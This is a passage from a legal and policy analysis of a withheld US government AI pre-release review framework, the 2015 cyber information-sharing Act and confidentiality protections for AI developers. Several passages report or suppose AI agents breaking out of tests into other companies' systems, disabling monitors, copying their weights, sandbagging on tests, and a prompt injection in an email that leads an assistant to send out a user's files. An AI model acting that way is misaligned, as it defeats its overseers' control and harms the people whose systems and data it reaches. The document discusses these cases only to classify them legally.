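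On September 15 Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four items: the framework's text, any terms for joining GOLD EAGLE that the government had given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs. It dropped its request for a general list of the companies that had joined or considered joining. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the two sides that month.

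The agreement produced no documents. On October 30 ONCD wrote on behalf of all four agencies that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would withhold every page. It said it could not reasonably separate any part for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and its accompanying index in detail.

### What the index lists

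A person who sues for a withheld document has to argue about something that only the agency has read. To reduce this disadvantage, the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973) that an agency must itemize what it is withholding and why. The resulting list, called a Vaughn index, describes each record without revealing its contents and names the exemption that the agency thinks applies, so that the requester can challenge the entries and a judge can rule on them.

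| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31, 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24, 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index lists no document described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Either the government never gave companies such a document or the search missed it. A requester can ask a judge to decide whether a search was adequate.

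Officials sent the earliest partner message on June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so they were telling companies which customers could have early access before they had finished writing the rules. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) appeared the same day and quotes a memo from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling staff that a limited release was "not our preferred long term model". The message may have concerned OpenAI, or Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the government was then allowing back only for selected organizations.

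### Can the government withhold the framework?

The D.C. Circuit (2025) restated that Exemption 1 applies only to information properly classified under Executive Order 13526, the general order on national security information. The official's apparent concession in August is therefore awkward for the government. The order does let an agency classify material after someone has requested it, but only document by document and under the direction of the agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official. If ONCD classified the framework after August 7, it will need to show that it followed this procedure. If it had classified the framework earlier, it will need to explain why an official told reporters otherwise.

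The government could still win. Officials may share classified information with company staff who hold security clearances, and judges don't usually treat an anonymous remark to a reporter as an official disclosure. Judges also defer heavily to officials' predictions about national security. According to Bot Mutiny, the government predicted that disclosure could cause "grave damage", which is close to the "exceptionally grave damage" that defines top-secret information. It is hard to believe that all seven pages could cause that much damage. Passages revealing the classified threshold, or exactly where officials store unreleased models, might do so, but not a 30-day deadline that the president has already published in an executive order.

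The claim under Exemption 3 is weaker. It relies on the 2015 Act, which protects information about cyber threats and defenses that companies share with the government. The framework is a set of rules that officials wrote and presented to companies, so the information went the other way. Before the government invoked the Act against it, Protect Democracy made a similar point about GOLD EAGLE, arguing that the Act's protections "shield participants' information sharing" and don't authorize the program itself. The government's best reply would be that parts of the framework repeat security measures a developer had described to officials in confidence. That might protect a few sentences, but not the procedure for submitting a model.

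The foreseeable-harm rule doesn't apply to Exemption 3. If a judge accepted the broad reading, agencies in other cases could also keep their own procedures secret because those procedures concerned cybersecurity, without showing that publication would cause harm.

The government cites three privileges under Exemption 5, which cover internal deliberation, legal advice, and communications with the president and his close advisers. The framework appears to be a decision rather than deliberation about one, and it was not purely internal, since officials went through it with companies on August 4. Officials may answer that the Word file dated July 31 is an internal version that no company saw. In that case, they have not yet accounted for the version they showed the companies.

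The presidential privilege is more useful to the government because it can cover final documents as well as drafts. Agencies used Exemption 5 to withhold entire plans they had written under a 2021 order on voting. *America First Legal Foundation v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (D.D.C. 2023) describes how White House staff used those plans to prepare advice for the president. The AI framework, by contrast, is meant to tell developers how to deal with the government. A closer comparison is *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), in which Judge Ellen Huvelle ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid. The White House had circulated the directive widely as guidance for agencies, and she refused to let the privilege protect what she called, in effect, governance by "secret law".

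### The draft order and the question of legal authority

The government has a much stronger case for withholding the draft executive order. The draft dates from nine days before President Trump signed the final version, and it reportedly includes a discussion of legal authority between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch on legal questions. Exemption 5 exists largely to protect exchanges like this, since officials might be less willing to question a plan's legality in writing if they expected the public to read their doubts.

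But the government also identifies this draft as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. A judge could therefore uphold the withholding and leave the public unable to see what law the government relies on for either one. Protect Democracy's best argument would be that officials later adopted the draft's legal reasoning as their settled position, because an agency can lose the privilege that way. In 2014, though, the D.C. Circuit let the Justice Department withhold an opinion the same office had written for the FBI, since the FBI had not adopted it as its own policy.

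A FOIA suit can't force the government to write down a legal justification, either. If no other record exists, Congress could demand an explanation, or a company harmed by a decision could sue over the decision itself.

### Whose information is in the partner lists?

The government says it withheld the 28 messages because the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to ONCD. This is a good argument under Exemption 4, because many companies keep their customer lists private. Officials wrote the messages, but under the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the FAA and Boeing, an agency can withhold its own words when they would reveal what a company told it in confidence. Suppose a developer submits the names of 40 customers and officials approve 25. A message naming those 25 would disclose part of the developer's customer list, even though the approval was the government's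 decision.

Exemption 4 could protect only names that the developer supplied. If officials added a bank that the developer had never proposed, the exemption wouldn't cover the bank's name, because it came from the government. So the more partners officials choose themselves, the fewer names they can withhold under the exemption. A name also loses protection if the developer has already announced the partnership.

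The letter's claim that nothing in the 46 pages can be separated deserves the closest scrutiny of any it makes, because the messages may contain other information even if every name is exempt. Officials could probably black out the names and release the dates, the standard wording and any general conditions they attached to access. Their reasons for rejecting a customer would be harder to classify. A statement such as "this hospital's network is insecure" might repeat something the developer had reported, while "we are giving priority to power companies" is a government policy.

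Exemption 1 might cover the names for a different reason. A foreign spy could use a list of organizations holding an unreleased model with advanced hacking ability to work out where to look for a copy. But the government would still have to show that it had classified the names. It describes all but one of these records as emails to AI companies, which would be an unusual way to send classified information. The 2015 Act is a poor fit here too, because a customer's name doesn't by itself describe a security flaw or a defense against one.

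As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds. If the parties can't settle, the judge could privately read the records, which are only 60 pages, before deciding.

### The case for publishing the rules

Protect Democracy's main concern is favoritism. Early access to a leading model can be worth a lot to a bank or a software company, and officials now help decide who gets it. The group's request cited a Wall Street Journal report that President Trump takes a close personal interest in how much companies donate to his political causes. Protect Democracy offered no evidence that a donation had affected a review, but its argument doesn't depend on any. Unless officials publish their criteria, neither Congress nor a company they turn down can check a decision against them to see whether it was fair. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer, told Marcus that secrecy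 of this kind is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

Outside developers also need the rules to plan. A start-up that expects to finish a powerful model in the spring would want to know whether the model might count as covered, which office to call and how long to allow for the review. Open-weight developers, already unsure how the rules treat them, can't check the text either. Independent testers also lack information about the review. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy argued that the people now working on safeguards couldn't know whether the government's review tests for the same failure.

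Publication might help less than its supporters expect, because the framework may leave these questions open. In September, sources told Axios that it was still unclear how to approach the government, who would review the models and how to define a covered model. One of them described the definition as "you know what I mean". A White House official replied only that the government was still working with industry to carry out the framework. If companies that have attended the briefings are unsure what the rules require, outsiders might not learn much from reading all seven pages. But they could at least point out the gaps, which would give officials more reason to fill them.

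### The government's case for secrecy

Officials have said little in public to defend the decision beyond the remark about broadcasting and the national security claims in the October letter, but there are serious arguments for it. A developer that knew exactly what the government tests for could train its model to score just below the threshold. Foreign rivals could learn which abilities American agencies fear most, and thieves could use a description of how officials store unreleased models to plan a break-in.

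The program also depends on goodwill. Companies cooperate because they want to be in the government's "good graces", a source told Axios, and they might be less open if they thought their dealings with officials would end up in the news. A private framework is also easier to revise, which is useful while officials are still working out what they want.

The arguments about testing and storage support withholding particular details, but they don't explain why the public can't know who reviews a model or how a company applies. The argument from goodwill applies mainly to what companies disclose, since a developer doesn't give up a secret when the government publishes its own procedure. Rules that are easy to revise help officials but make it harder for companies to plan.

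### Company secrets and government rules

In the October letter, the government made the same decision about developers' customer lists and its own procedures. But the reasons for keeping each secret are different, and disclosure would harm different people.

| Information | Who would be harmed by its release? | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods, unreleased weights and unannounced customers | The developer | Strong, though it weakens as the developer makes things public |
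| Test questions and the threshold for covered models | The public, if developers or foreign states could evade the test | Strong |
| Details of how officials store models | The developer and the public | Strong |
| Who reviews a model, how to apply and how long it takes | Probably nobody | Weak |
| How officials choose trusted partners | Perhaps officials who had chosen unfairly | Weak, apart from facts about particular companies |
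| What confidentiality the government promises | Probably nobody | Weak |

Developers have the most to gain from publication of the confidentiality terms. Axios reported that the framework was supposed to set out the confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure requirements that the executive order left undefined. A company outside the process can't read those terms before deciding whether to approach the government.

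Even a company that has read the classified framework might struggle to use it. If a journalist requests the company's files, the framework could be good evidence that the government promised to keep them private, which may matter under Exemption 4. But the company can't easily quote a classified promise in open court. It would be safer if the government made the same promise in a public document or in an agreement with the company.

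## Does the 2015 cyber information-sharing law cover what AI developers find?

The 2015 Act is a public statute that sets out in advance how the government must treat certain information from companies. Most developers cannot read such rules in the framework. Congress passed the Act after the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which had shown that foreign states would target private companies, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). The Act encourages companies to warn officials and one another about threats to computer systems. Participation is voluntary, and the Act gives agencies no power to demand information or to make a federal contract conditional on sharing it.

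The Act predates generative AI. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, notes that the Act doesn't specifically address artificial intelligence. Whether the Act protects a hazard finding therefore depends on how broadly its general definitions are interpreted.

### What is a cyber threat indicator?

Most of the Act's protections apply to "cyber threat indicators". Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), an indicator is information that is "necessary to describe or identify" any of the following:

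- malicious probing of a system for weaknesses
- a security vulnerability, or a way of exploiting one
- a method of defeating a security control
- a method of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- malicious remote access to a system, or control of it
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of stolen data
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids its disclosure

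The law defines several of these terms. A security vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A security control is a safeguard against unauthorized efforts to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its information. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in such an effort. All three definitions depend on harm to an information system or its information, so a danger to people doesn't count unless it involves such harm.

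The word "necessary" also limits what the Act protects. If a 60-page safety report contains two pages describing a flaw in hospital software, the Act probably protects only those two pages.

The Act also protects "defensive measures". These are techniques, devices or other measures, applied to an information system, that detect, prevent or mitigate a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. A software patch is one example. A tool that breaks into someone else's system without consent doesn't qualify.

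Finally, the company must share the information for a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting a system or its information from a threat or vulnerability. A developer that reports a flaw so that the software's maker can fix it clearly has such a purpose. The claim is weaker if the developer sends officials a list of flaws to show how capable its new model is, though it could also be trying to get the flaws fixed.

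### What the Act protects against

The Act lets companies share indicators "notwithstanding any other provision of law" (U.S. Code, *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*), even when a privacy statute would normally forbid the disclosure. DHS and DOJ's *NonFederal Entity Sharing Guidance* (2024) confirms that this permission applies even where the protection from lawsuits doesn't. But the Act doesn't override contracts, so a developer that finds a flaw while testing a customer's software under a nondisclosure agreement should check the agreement before reporting it.

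**Lawsuits.** The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) bars lawsuits against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator in accordance with the Act, and it requires courts to dismiss them promptly. This protection covers only sharing and receiving. A developer should win if a software maker sues it for telling officials about a flaw in the maker's product. But the Act offers no defense if a hospital sues the developer for releasing a model that helped an attacker break in, because that suit is about the release. The Act also creates no duty for a company to warn others or to act on an indicator it receives.

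**Records requests.** The section of the U.S. Code on sharing with the federal government requires agencies to withhold indicators from the public "without discretion". Agencies don't have to show that disclosure would cause harm. The government cited this rule when it withheld its review framework. State and local records laws can't force disclosure either. One exception is a criminal prosecution in which another law requires disclosure.

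**Privilege and trade secrets.** A company that shows its lawyer's advice to an outsider can lose the right to keep that advice from an opponent in court. But sharing an indicator with the government under the Act doesn't waive any legal privilege or trade secret protection. The company may also designate the indicator as its "commercial, financial, and proprietary information", which could help if a judge doubted that a hazard finding was commercial.

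No federal, state, tribal or local government may use an indicator to regulate a company's "lawful activities", including through an enforcement action, but this protection doesn't extend to unlawful activities. Agencies with specific authority over cybersecurity may still use indicators to inform rules about information systems, and prosecutors may use them in cases of computer fraud, espionage or trade secret theft. The protection applies to the copy shared under the Act. If another law requires the company to report the same facts to a regulator, the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* preserves both that duty and the regulator's right to use the second report.

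The 2015 Act lets rival companies exchange indicators, or help each other prevent and investigate threats, without violating federal or state antitrust law. They still can't fix prices, divide up markets, or exchange customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". So OpenAI and Google could share information about a software flaw, but they couldn't use the Act to agree on release dates or swap lists of trusted partners. A proposed AI version of this clause would have to deal with the same limits.

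### How the information must reach the government

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information it knows to be about a specific person, unless that information is directly related to the threat. It can do this by hand or with software. Suppose a developer wants to report a conversation in which a user tricked its model into revealing stored passwords. The developer should remove an unrelated passage about a patient's illness, but it could keep an account name that helps identify the attacker. The company must also protect the indicator against unauthorized access.

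The protection from lawsuits also depends on how a company sends indicators to the government. The Act told the Department of Homeland Security to set up a process for receiving indicators, and made it the government's channel for those that arrive by email, web form or automated feed. The department's Automated Indicator Sharing system passes technical data directly between computers. Squire Patton Boggs' *DHS Releases Final Guidance on Sharing Cyber Threat Information* (2016) explains that companies using the system receive the protection if they meet the Act's other terms. To join, a company signs an agreement and connects a server. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a participant could also report manually and still be protected.

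The Act makes two exceptions. A company that has already shared an indicator may talk to any federal agency about it to describe the threat or develop a defense. A regulated company may tell its federal regulator about a threat.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and doesn't regulate developers. If a developer emails CAISI about a newly found flaw, the Act's rules on records requests, privilege and regulatory use should still apply, because they cover indicators shared with the federal government in general. The bar on lawsuits may not apply, though. It would be safer to submit the flaw to Homeland Security first and then discuss it with CAISI. The channel rule mentions only electronic methods, so a developer could argue that the bar also covers a briefing in person, but that is a less certain basis for sharing sensitive information.

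The president could give Commerce its own channel by certifying to Congress, at least 30 days in advance, that a second channel is necessary. He couldn't do the same for the NSA, which runs the classified test for covered models, because the Act excludes the Department of Defense, explicitly including the NSA.

The official channel also spreads information widely. Homeland Security must pass indicators to the other "appropriate Federal entities", which the U.S. Code lists as Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice, the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and it may pass them to other agencies. All of them must follow the Act's limits on use, but the Act doesn't ensure that only a few CAISI scientists will learn of a developer's report of an unpatched flaw.

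The Act doesn't cover sharing with or by foreign governments. A developer that reports a flaw to Britain's AI Security Institute can't rely on it, and neither can the institute when it reports the flaw to CAISI, although Exemption 4 may still apply.

### Five findings under the definitions

| Finding | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| A software flaw found by a model | Yes |
| A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards | Yes, if the safeguard protects a computer system or its data; otherwise arguable or no |
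| A weakness in a cryptographic algorithm | Probably, if it could help an attacker; arguable if it is purely theoretical |
| A test showing help with biological weapons | No |
| Signs that a model evades oversight | Probably, if the model breaks through a security control; probably not if it only deceives its testers |

Suppose a model discovers that a hospital's login page accepts any password longer than 200 characters. This flaw is a security vulnerability under the law's definition, whether a person or a model found it. The law also covers instructions for exploiting it.

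The Act protects the developer for reporting the flaw, but not for how the model found it. If the model broke into the hospital's network without permission, the developer could still face a claim under computer-crime law. The Justice Department tells prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) points out that this policy doesn't bind private litigants and that any administration can change it.

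If Meta reported the incident in which its Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another company's service, the Act should cover its description of the flaw, the method of entry and the resulting harm. It is less likely to cover an explanation of how Meta trained the model, because officials wouldn't normally need that to identify the threat.

Whether the law covers a prompt that defeats an AI model's safeguards depends on whether the safeguard is a "security control". Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email, and an AI assistant that reads the email sends the user's files to the attacker. The instruction defeats a control that protects information, so a description of it is a cyber threat indicator under the law.

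A prompt that persuades a model to write malicious software is a harder case. The definition refers to "an information system", not only the developer's own, so the developer could argue that its refusal training protects other people's computers. But the training restricts what the model writes, and someone would still have to use the software to attack a system. A prompt that only makes the model explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen falls outside the definition, because the safeguard it defeats protects people rather than information systems. If a single prompt defeats all the safeguards, the developer could reasonably report it as a cyber finding.

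The Act also excludes actions that only violate a consumer's terms of service. This could be a problem for reports of distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a rival's model, because the attacker may only have asked many questions. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make "a good argument" that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. But he wants Congress to add new definitions for threats such as distillation.

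**A cryptographic weakness.** Encryption is a technical control that protects information, and a program that uses a weak algorithm has an attribute that could help someone defeat that control. The Act's definition of a vulnerability also includes a flaw in a "procedure", which could describe the algorithm itself. A method that lets an attacker read encrypted messages in a week should therefore qualify. It is less clear whether a mathematical result that reduces the time for an attack from a trillion years to a billion would qualify, because the attack is still impractical, although researchers might build on the result. The Act permits sharing only if it is consistent with the protection of classified information, so if the government lawfully classifies the details of a weakness, the Act doesn't permit a developer to share them with other companies.

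A test result showing that a model can guide a novice through producing a pathogen isn't a "cyber threat indicator" under the Act, however serious the danger, because it doesn't describe a threat to an information system. The Act mentions weapons of mass destruction only in its list of purposes for which officials may use indicators, and that list doesn't change what counts as one. If a company reports a hacked laboratory, for example, officials may use the report to prevent a biological attack. Only a part of the test that involved computer security, such as the model hacking into a company that makes DNA, could qualify as an indicator.

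**Signs that a model evades oversight.** A model that escapes from its test environment, switches off a monitoring program or copies its own weights to another server has probably defeated a security control. The developer's account would describe the method and the vulnerability that allowed it. The law's definition of a threat refers to an "action" and doesn't require a human to take it, so it can cover a model's actions even if Congress had human attackers in mind. A description of how OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems should qualify under any reading, since Hugging Face hadn't authorized the access.

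A model that deliberately does badly on a test to hide how capable it is has misled its developer, but it hasn't harmed a computer system or gained access to information. The developer could argue that the test is a control that keeps dangerous models away from other people's networks. That argument stretches the definition a long way, and a careful lawyer wouldn't rely on it.

People outside the AI companies are also concerned about this uncertainty. In a November report described in Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Act's age makes it difficult to report AI-specific threats.

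### Sharing a finding and giving access to a model

A developer that gives CAISI a model to test isn't sharing an indicator, because officials don't need the model's weights to identify a flaw that the developer can describe in a page. The Act therefore probably doesn't protect the weights, or the training recipe, release date and customer list that may come with them.

The developer might call the model a defensive measure if officials used it to find and repair flaws in government networks. That argument could work for a finished security tool, but it is much weaker when officials are testing an unreleased model to learn what damage it could do, especially if the developer has removed its safeguards.

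General test scores are also hard to fit into the Act. Suppose a developer reports that its model completed 34 of 40 hacking exercises. The government wants this information when it decides whether a model is a covered frontier model, but the score doesn't describe any particular vulnerability, method or attack. The developer could argue that the score is an "attribute of a cybersecurity threat". But the Act defines a threat as an action, and an ability that nobody has used yet is not an action. The written solutions to the exercises might contain indicators even if the score doesn't.

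The Act protects what companies share with the government, so a flaw that CAISI's own testers find doesn't qualify for protection just because they were using a company's model. The developer can't fix this by sending the finding back to CAISI, since CAISI would still have its original record.

### GOLD EAGLE and the route through Carnegie Mellon

The government's new clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, handles software flaws, the type of finding that best fits the Act. It opened on July 14, 2026, under section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409. The Treasury houses it and runs it with Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency and the Department of War. Companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is separate from the pre-release review under section 3, although a developer might use both for the same model.

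K&L Gates and *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describe how a report moves through the system:

1. A company submits a flaw that it has found with AI to the GOLD EAGLE platform.
2. The clearinghouse confirms that the flaw is real, removes duplicate reports and decides which flaws are most urgent.
3. It sends selected reports to the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a website where the people who find flaws can work privately with the companies that must fix them.
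4. Coordinators arrange a repair and a time to disclose the flaw.
5. The clearinghouse helps to get the information and the patch to software makers, government agencies and critical infrastructure.

VINCE is older than GOLD EAGLE. The CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988 and has run the VINCE site since 2020. Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency already used the site for its own disclosure program, and it tells people with traditional vulnerability reports to keep submitting them there. A company under attack should use the normal incident-reporting channels.

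A senior White House official said at the launch that the 2015 Act made GOLD EAGLE possible and that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the Act weren't renewed, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. But the Act may not protect every report a company sends. K&L Gates says it is unclear whether a submission through a university's platform counts as sharing with the federal government, and whether the submission must go through the official channel.

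The Act's definitions suggest that the answer could differ from one protection to another. The Act defines a federal entity as a department, an agency or a component of one. The Software Engineering Institute is a research center sponsored by the Department of War and operated by Carnegie Mellon, a private university. If a court treated the institute as a private entity, a company that reported a flaw to it wouldn't have to use the Homeland Security channel to be protected from lawsuits, because that condition applies only to sharing with the federal government. But the Act's exemption from FOIA might not apply until the report reached an agency.

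If the court treated the institute as acting for the government, the company could more easily claim the exemption from FOIA. It would then have to show that it had used the proper channel. The Act assigns that channel to Homeland Security, but GOLD EAGLE is housed in the Treasury. The cybersecurity agency's role in the clearinghouse would help the company's argument, especially if Homeland Security formally declared GOLD EAGLE part of its process.

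The institute's status offers some practical reassurance. Research centers of this kind must avoid conflicts of interest and generally can't compete with private companies, so they have less reason to misuse a company's secrets. But they must also be open with their government sponsor about their affairs, so a company that wanted to keep a report from the Department of War would need to ask what the institute has to pass on.

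Written terms could settle many of these questions. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* suggests that the contract for joining GOLD EAGLE could provide protection if the Act doesn't. As of July, the government hadn't published any guidance on confidentiality, and the October index of withheld records didn't list any terms for joining. A contract could limit what the government does with a report, but unlike the Act, it couldn't stop an outsider from suing.

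### The lapses since 2025

Congress originally set the Act to expire after almost ten years. It has since renewed the Act for a few months at a time, twice after it had already expired.

| Dates | Status | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| December 18, 2015, to September 30, 2025 | In force | Original law |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed | Congress didn't renew it |
| November 12, 2025, to January 30, 2026 | In force | Extension in the bill that ended a government shutdown |
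| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed | The extension ran out |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force | Extension in the appropriations act for 2026 |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force | Extension in a stopgap funding bill |

The dates of the two lapses come from the cybersecurity agency's guidance, as quoted by Bureaucracy Times. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* confirms the terms of the first extension. The House passed the latest extension on September 1, 2026, by 370 votes to 48, in a bill to keep the government open through the midterm elections (Santaliz, 2026, *House clears government shutdown threat before midterms*). DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported the new deadline of December 11.

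On December 8, three days before that deadline, House members introduced another stopgap. Matishak (2026) reported that day, in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, that the bill would fund the government through March 19, 2027, and extend the Act again. The Senate was still negotiating a larger package of year-end legislation.

Information that a company shared before a lapse stays protected. The Act remains in effect for anything a company did under it before the expiry date, and for information that others obtained as a result. If a developer properly reported a flaw on September 30, 2025, an agency still had to keep the report from the public in October. Mayer Brown gave clients the same advice in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025), three days after the first expiry.

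A developer that first reported the flaw on October 15, 2025, had less protection. It could lawfully share the information only if no other law prohibited it, because the Act no longer overrode such laws. It would have had to rely on Exemption 4 against a records request and on ordinary defenses against a lawsuit, and ordinary antitrust rules would have applied to its dealings with rivals. Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill that fall to restore protection from lawsuits retroactively, but Congress hasn't passed it.

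The government's sharing channel can stay open after the Act's legal protection expires. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2025) reported that the cybersecurity agency had no near-term plan to shut down its automated sharing system even if the Act expired. A company that sends reports automatically should therefore decide before the Act expires whether to continue afterward.

These gaps are a problem for pre-release consultation, which can last for weeks. Suppose a developer reports a flaw on December 10, the Act lapses on December 11, and the developer explains the flaw in more detail on December 14. The first report would keep its protection, but the new details in the second might have none.

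### Why the Senate hasn't renewed it

The dispute over renewal is mostly about free speech and has little to do with AI or how well the Act works. Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security committee, won't support a long extension unless it includes his free speech amendment. He told Roll Call that the amendment would stop the government from sending the FBI to social media companies to restrict what people say. Paul objects to the cybersecurity agency's past work on online disinformation. Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the agency with the Act, which share the initials CISA.

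Peters and Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, want to renew the Act for ten years without changes. Trump administration officials have also asked for a straightforward renewal. In 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would extend the Act through 2035 with some changes, but the full House hadn't voted on it by October 2026.

Supporters have also tried to renew the Act through the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The House's version includes a ten-year extension, but the Senate's doesn't (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). On November 1, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the House's version. They argued that AI had shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that uses it, so defenders need to share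 information faster.

Paul will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027. Matishak expects the committee's next chair to be Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who co-sponsored Peters's bill to renew the Act unchanged. That improves the chances of a long extension, but an unchanged Act would leave the doubts about jailbreaks, test scores and deceptive models unresolved until 2035. Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal, which would keep the current protections while Congress writes new definitions for AI.

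## Which other promises of secrecy bind the government?

The 2015 Act and Exemption 4 both leave gaps, and neither does much about an official who leaks a file or a spy who steals one. For protection against leaks and theft, a developer must rely on an executive order, several older statutes and any agreement it has signed with the government. Many of these promises carry penalties, but usually only the government can impose them.

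### The executive order's own promise

The confidentiality wording in Executive Order 14409 is an instruction from the president to his agencies. He can change it or discipline an official who ignores it, but a developer can do neither. Section 5(c) rules out enforceable rights against the United States and against its "officers, employees, or agents, or any other person", so a developer couldn't use the order to sue a contractor that leaked its model.

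Most executive orders contain a clause like this. A developer could still sue on a contract with the same confidentiality terms, but it is unclear whether the private framework amounts to one. Nolan reports that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement. However, a contract with the United States generally requires an official with actual authority to commit the government, and informal agreement at a meeting is poor evidence of a contract.

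Developers may also have little leverage to ask for better terms. A law firm's analysis on the legal commentary site Mondaq suggests the review could become nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that declined might attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation.

### Cooperative research agreements

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) lets a federal laboratory and an outside partner work together on specified research. Under section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and other resources, but not money, while the partner can also contribute money. The definition of a laboratory is broad enough to include NIST.

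The statute bars the laboratory from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the partner, and this ban has no end date. Because the statute leaves officials no discretion, an agency could probably treat it as an Exemption 3 statute and refuse a records request for that information.

The statute also lets the laboratory's director keep a result of the work secret, and exempt it from FOIA, for up to five years. The result must be something that would have counted as confidential commercial information had it come from the partner. This fills the gap in Exemption 4, which doesn't cover information the government generates itself. If CAISI staff asked a model 200 biology questions under a CRADA, the director could withhold the score even though the staff had produced it.

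The result must still be commercial in nature, which is doubtful for some hazard findings. The director may protect results but doesn't have to, so a developer should get a commitment in the agreement before testing starts. Protection lasts five years, which is longer than the commercial life of most models, but a method of making a pathogen would be just as dangerous after that. In 2021 Congress let agencies extend the period to 30 years for information that needs longer to reach the market, such as nuclear technology. A developer that plans to sell its model a month after the test would have little basis for requesting the extension.

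A CRADA also has drawbacks for the developer. If the developer's staff invent something during the joint work, such as a new safeguard, the company can keep the title but must normally give the government a free and permanent license to use the invention. The head of the agency can also reserve 30 days to reject or change a proposed agreement, which is as long as the entire access window under the executive order. A developer would therefore need to start negotiating well before its model was ready.

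Section 3710a sets no penalty for a breach, but a partner may be able to sue for damages in the US Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large money claims against the government. In *Spectrum Sciences & Software v. United States* (2008), that court held the Air Force liable for breaking a CRADA by disclosing a company's confidential information.

### What has CAISI signed?

The public evidence suggests that CAISI's testing agreements with leading developers aren't CRADAs. In 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as memorandums of understanding. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, called them "non-legally binding". Axios reported that the renegotiated versions kept that label, but NIST used only the word "agreements" for the May 2026 deals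 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

CAISI signs CRADAs with other partners. In March 2026 it signed one with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for working with data that the owners can't share. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) named the type of agreement in its headline, so NIST would probably have mentioned it if the three deals in May had been CRADAs too.

A developer could argue that its memorandum is a CRADA, whatever its title, because Congress defined a CRADA as "any agreement" in which a laboratory and a partner contribute resources to specified research. The government could reply that NIST has a standard form for these agreements. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018) cites section 3710a in its first article and attaches a research plan. A memorandum with neither would suggest that the parties deliberately chose a different kind of agreement.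 It is also debatable whether testing a nearly finished product is research, although NIST's May announcement mentions "targeted research" alongside evaluations. A developer that wants the statute's protection should ask CAISI to cite it in the agreement.

NIST's announcements contain no confidentiality terms. According to them, the agreements have the "flexibility" to respond to advances in AI, which could also make it easier for officials to change how they handle a model. Even this much publicity was apparently unwelcome. A person familiar with the matter told the newsletter Axios' *AI+ Government* that CAISI was instructed to take down the May announcement shortly after posting it, while the White House worked out its order.

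If a memorandum isn't binding, a developer can't claim damages when officials break it. But a written promise of confidentiality would still be useful evidence under Exemption 4, and it might help the developer claim compensation under the Constitution.

### The Trade Secrets Act

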